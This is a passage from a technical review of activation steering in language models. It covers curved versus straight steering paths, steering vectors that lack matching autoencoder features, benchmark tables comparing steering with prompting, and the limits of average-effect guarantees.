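Some concepts have more than two values, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle in the hidden layers. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared straight and curved paths between such values in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions like "What is four days after Monday?", averaged the layer-28 vectors for each answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then replaced the model's vector with 50 successive points along either the curve or the straight line between two answers.

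Steering along the curve moved probability through neighbouring answers in order, while steering along the straight line often made it jump between distant ones. Near the midpoint of the line, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single answer. The researchers fitted a second curve to the model's ordinary output distributions and added up how far the steered outputs were from it along the path, with a lower total indicating more natural outputs.

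| Answers | Curved path | Straight path |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Wurgaft and colleagues chose a path through ordinary output distributions and searched for internal vectors that would produce it. This is more informative than checking that a curve through typical representations gives typical outputs, which might be expected. For weekdays, the curve through the averages explained 77% of the variation in the internal path they found, by a closest-point measure, while the straight line explained 42%. For ages, the curve explained 47% and the line 24%, so the match was far from exact.

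Both routes end at the same point, so the comparison matters more for partial steering, such as making a person in a prompt slightly older, than for getting the final answer. Points partway along the straight line may not correspond to intermediate ages.

A learned curve can also replace a fixed vector. In *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which steers image generators, an encoder e assigns each representation x a position on a curve c, and the edit adds

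c(e(x) + α) − c(e(x)).

If the curve is a straight line with direction w, this equals αw for every input, which is ordinary steering. Otherwise the added vector depends on where the input starts. *Curveball Steering* (2026) reports that its nonlinear method helped most where the representations were strongly curved.

These results concern concepts without a single direction, to which the intervention theorem does not apply.

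### Steering vectors without a matching feature

In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla tests a different assumption, that a vector which steers a concept also represents it. If it does, decomposing the vector with a sparse autoencoder should reveal the feature for that concept. Shukla tested 950 concepts with four steering methods at five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT. The matching feature was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases, not significantly above chance for any combination of method and layer. Vectors trained by gradient descent changed behaviour the most but were nearly orthogonal to the features for their concepts.

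Here the behaviour changed as intended, but the interpretation failed. The test cannot show why, because it relies on the dictionary containing a correctly labelled feature for each concept. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) cautions that such dictionaries are not guaranteed to be complete. An autoencoder may also split one concept among several features.

The distinction between probes and displacements makes the near-orthogonality less surprising. Gradient training pushes a vector towards ∇g, which transforms as a probe does. The autoencoder's features are displacements, because it adds them together to build representations. A probe and a displacement for the same concept can point in very different directions. Shukla's result is therefore strong evidence against inferring a vector's meaning from its success at steering, but weaker evidence against the existence of concept directions.

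### Failed premises and failed conclusions

When steering at a middle layer does not have the intended effect, at least one premise of the intervention theorem must have failed, but the failure alone does not show which one. The representation may have no single direction for the concept, the estimated vector may be wrong, or the later layers may have distorted the effect.

*RealControlBench* gives clear cases where the desired conclusion fails. It computes vectors from questions with and without an instruction such as "Answer in lowercase", then steers the model on 200 other questions without the instruction. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the instruction, either under contrastive activation addition (CAA) or with the instruction in the prompt.

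| Instruction | Qwen3-8B, CAA | Qwen3-8B, prompt | Llama-3.1-8B, CAA | Llama-3.1-8B, prompt | Gemma-2-9B, CAA | Gemma-2-9B, prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase only | 85 | 97.5 | 80.5 | 90 | 89 | 88.5 |
| One sentence | 67 | 94 | 28 | 93 | 13 | 86 |
| No commas | 29 | 95 | 20 | 91 | 59 | 92.5 |
| End with a question | 9 | 94 | 3.5 | 89 | 6 | 89 |
| End with "Hope this helps!" | 0 | 97.5 | 0 | 91.5 | 0 | 93.5 |

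These figures are biased in steering's favor, because the researchers chose the best layer and strength for each instruction on the same 200 questions they used for testing. Even so, Qwen ended only 9% of its answers with a question under the best CAA setting, compared with 16% without steering.

A fixed vector suits some instructions better than others. Writing in lowercase means favouring the same kind of token at every step, which a fixed vector can do. A closing sentence must appear once, at the right moment, so the required change in the odds depends on the position in the text. A prompt can produce this change because the later layers can attend to the instruction at every step. The benchmark's appendix derives a condition under which this continuing access lets a prompt outperform any single edit of the same size, but does not claim to show that this explains the measured gap.

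### The case for local and average success

One response is that steering never needed an exact theorem. For small a, the average change over a population of inputs is about

a v · E[∇g(h)],

so a vector works on average if it makes an acute angle with the *average* gradient. That is a far weaker requirement than a shared direction. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, the workshop paper behind Braun's thesis, reports a positive average effect for all seven types of prompt it used to compute vectors. Gao (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering*, a talk about that hypothesis, concludes that aggregate trends are reliable even though single outcomes are not.

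A steering strength chosen by testing can also work better than one derived from theory. The LessWrong post compared its validity radius with a standard recipe for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. The recipe's strength, tuned by trial and error, was between 3.1 and 53.7 times the radius, depending on the tolerance. The recipe removed the knowledge and kept general ability above the required level. Staying within the radius removed less of the knowledge and, at every tolerance, reduced general ability too much.

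Tests also provide a guarantee that requires no assumption about linearity. If steering succeeds on all of 300 randomly chosen inputs, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 1% of inputs from the same source.

However, such a guarantee covers only what the tests measured, on the kind of input sampled and at the steering strength used. In the forgetting experiment, the next higher strength on the list damaged the model's general ability. In *RealControlBench*, improvements in reasoning on one set of problems did not consistently carry over to others. A user who can choose the prompts may also search for the 1% that fail.

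An average effect is weaker still, because it doesn't determine how often steering fails. If steering raises the target log-odds by 2 on 80% of inputs and lowers them by 1 on the other 20%, the average is still an increase of 1.4. The workshop paper found that steering often moved individual inputs in the wrong direction.

Aggregate scores can also hide a complete failure on one group of inputs. In another *RealControlBench* task, models had to label an agent's actions as safe or unsafe. When the agent's task had a harmful goal, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B labelled every action unsafe under every method tested, with or without steering. They therefore misjudged every safe action, including refusals to carry out the task, but Qwen's F1 score, a common summary of detection performance, was 64%.
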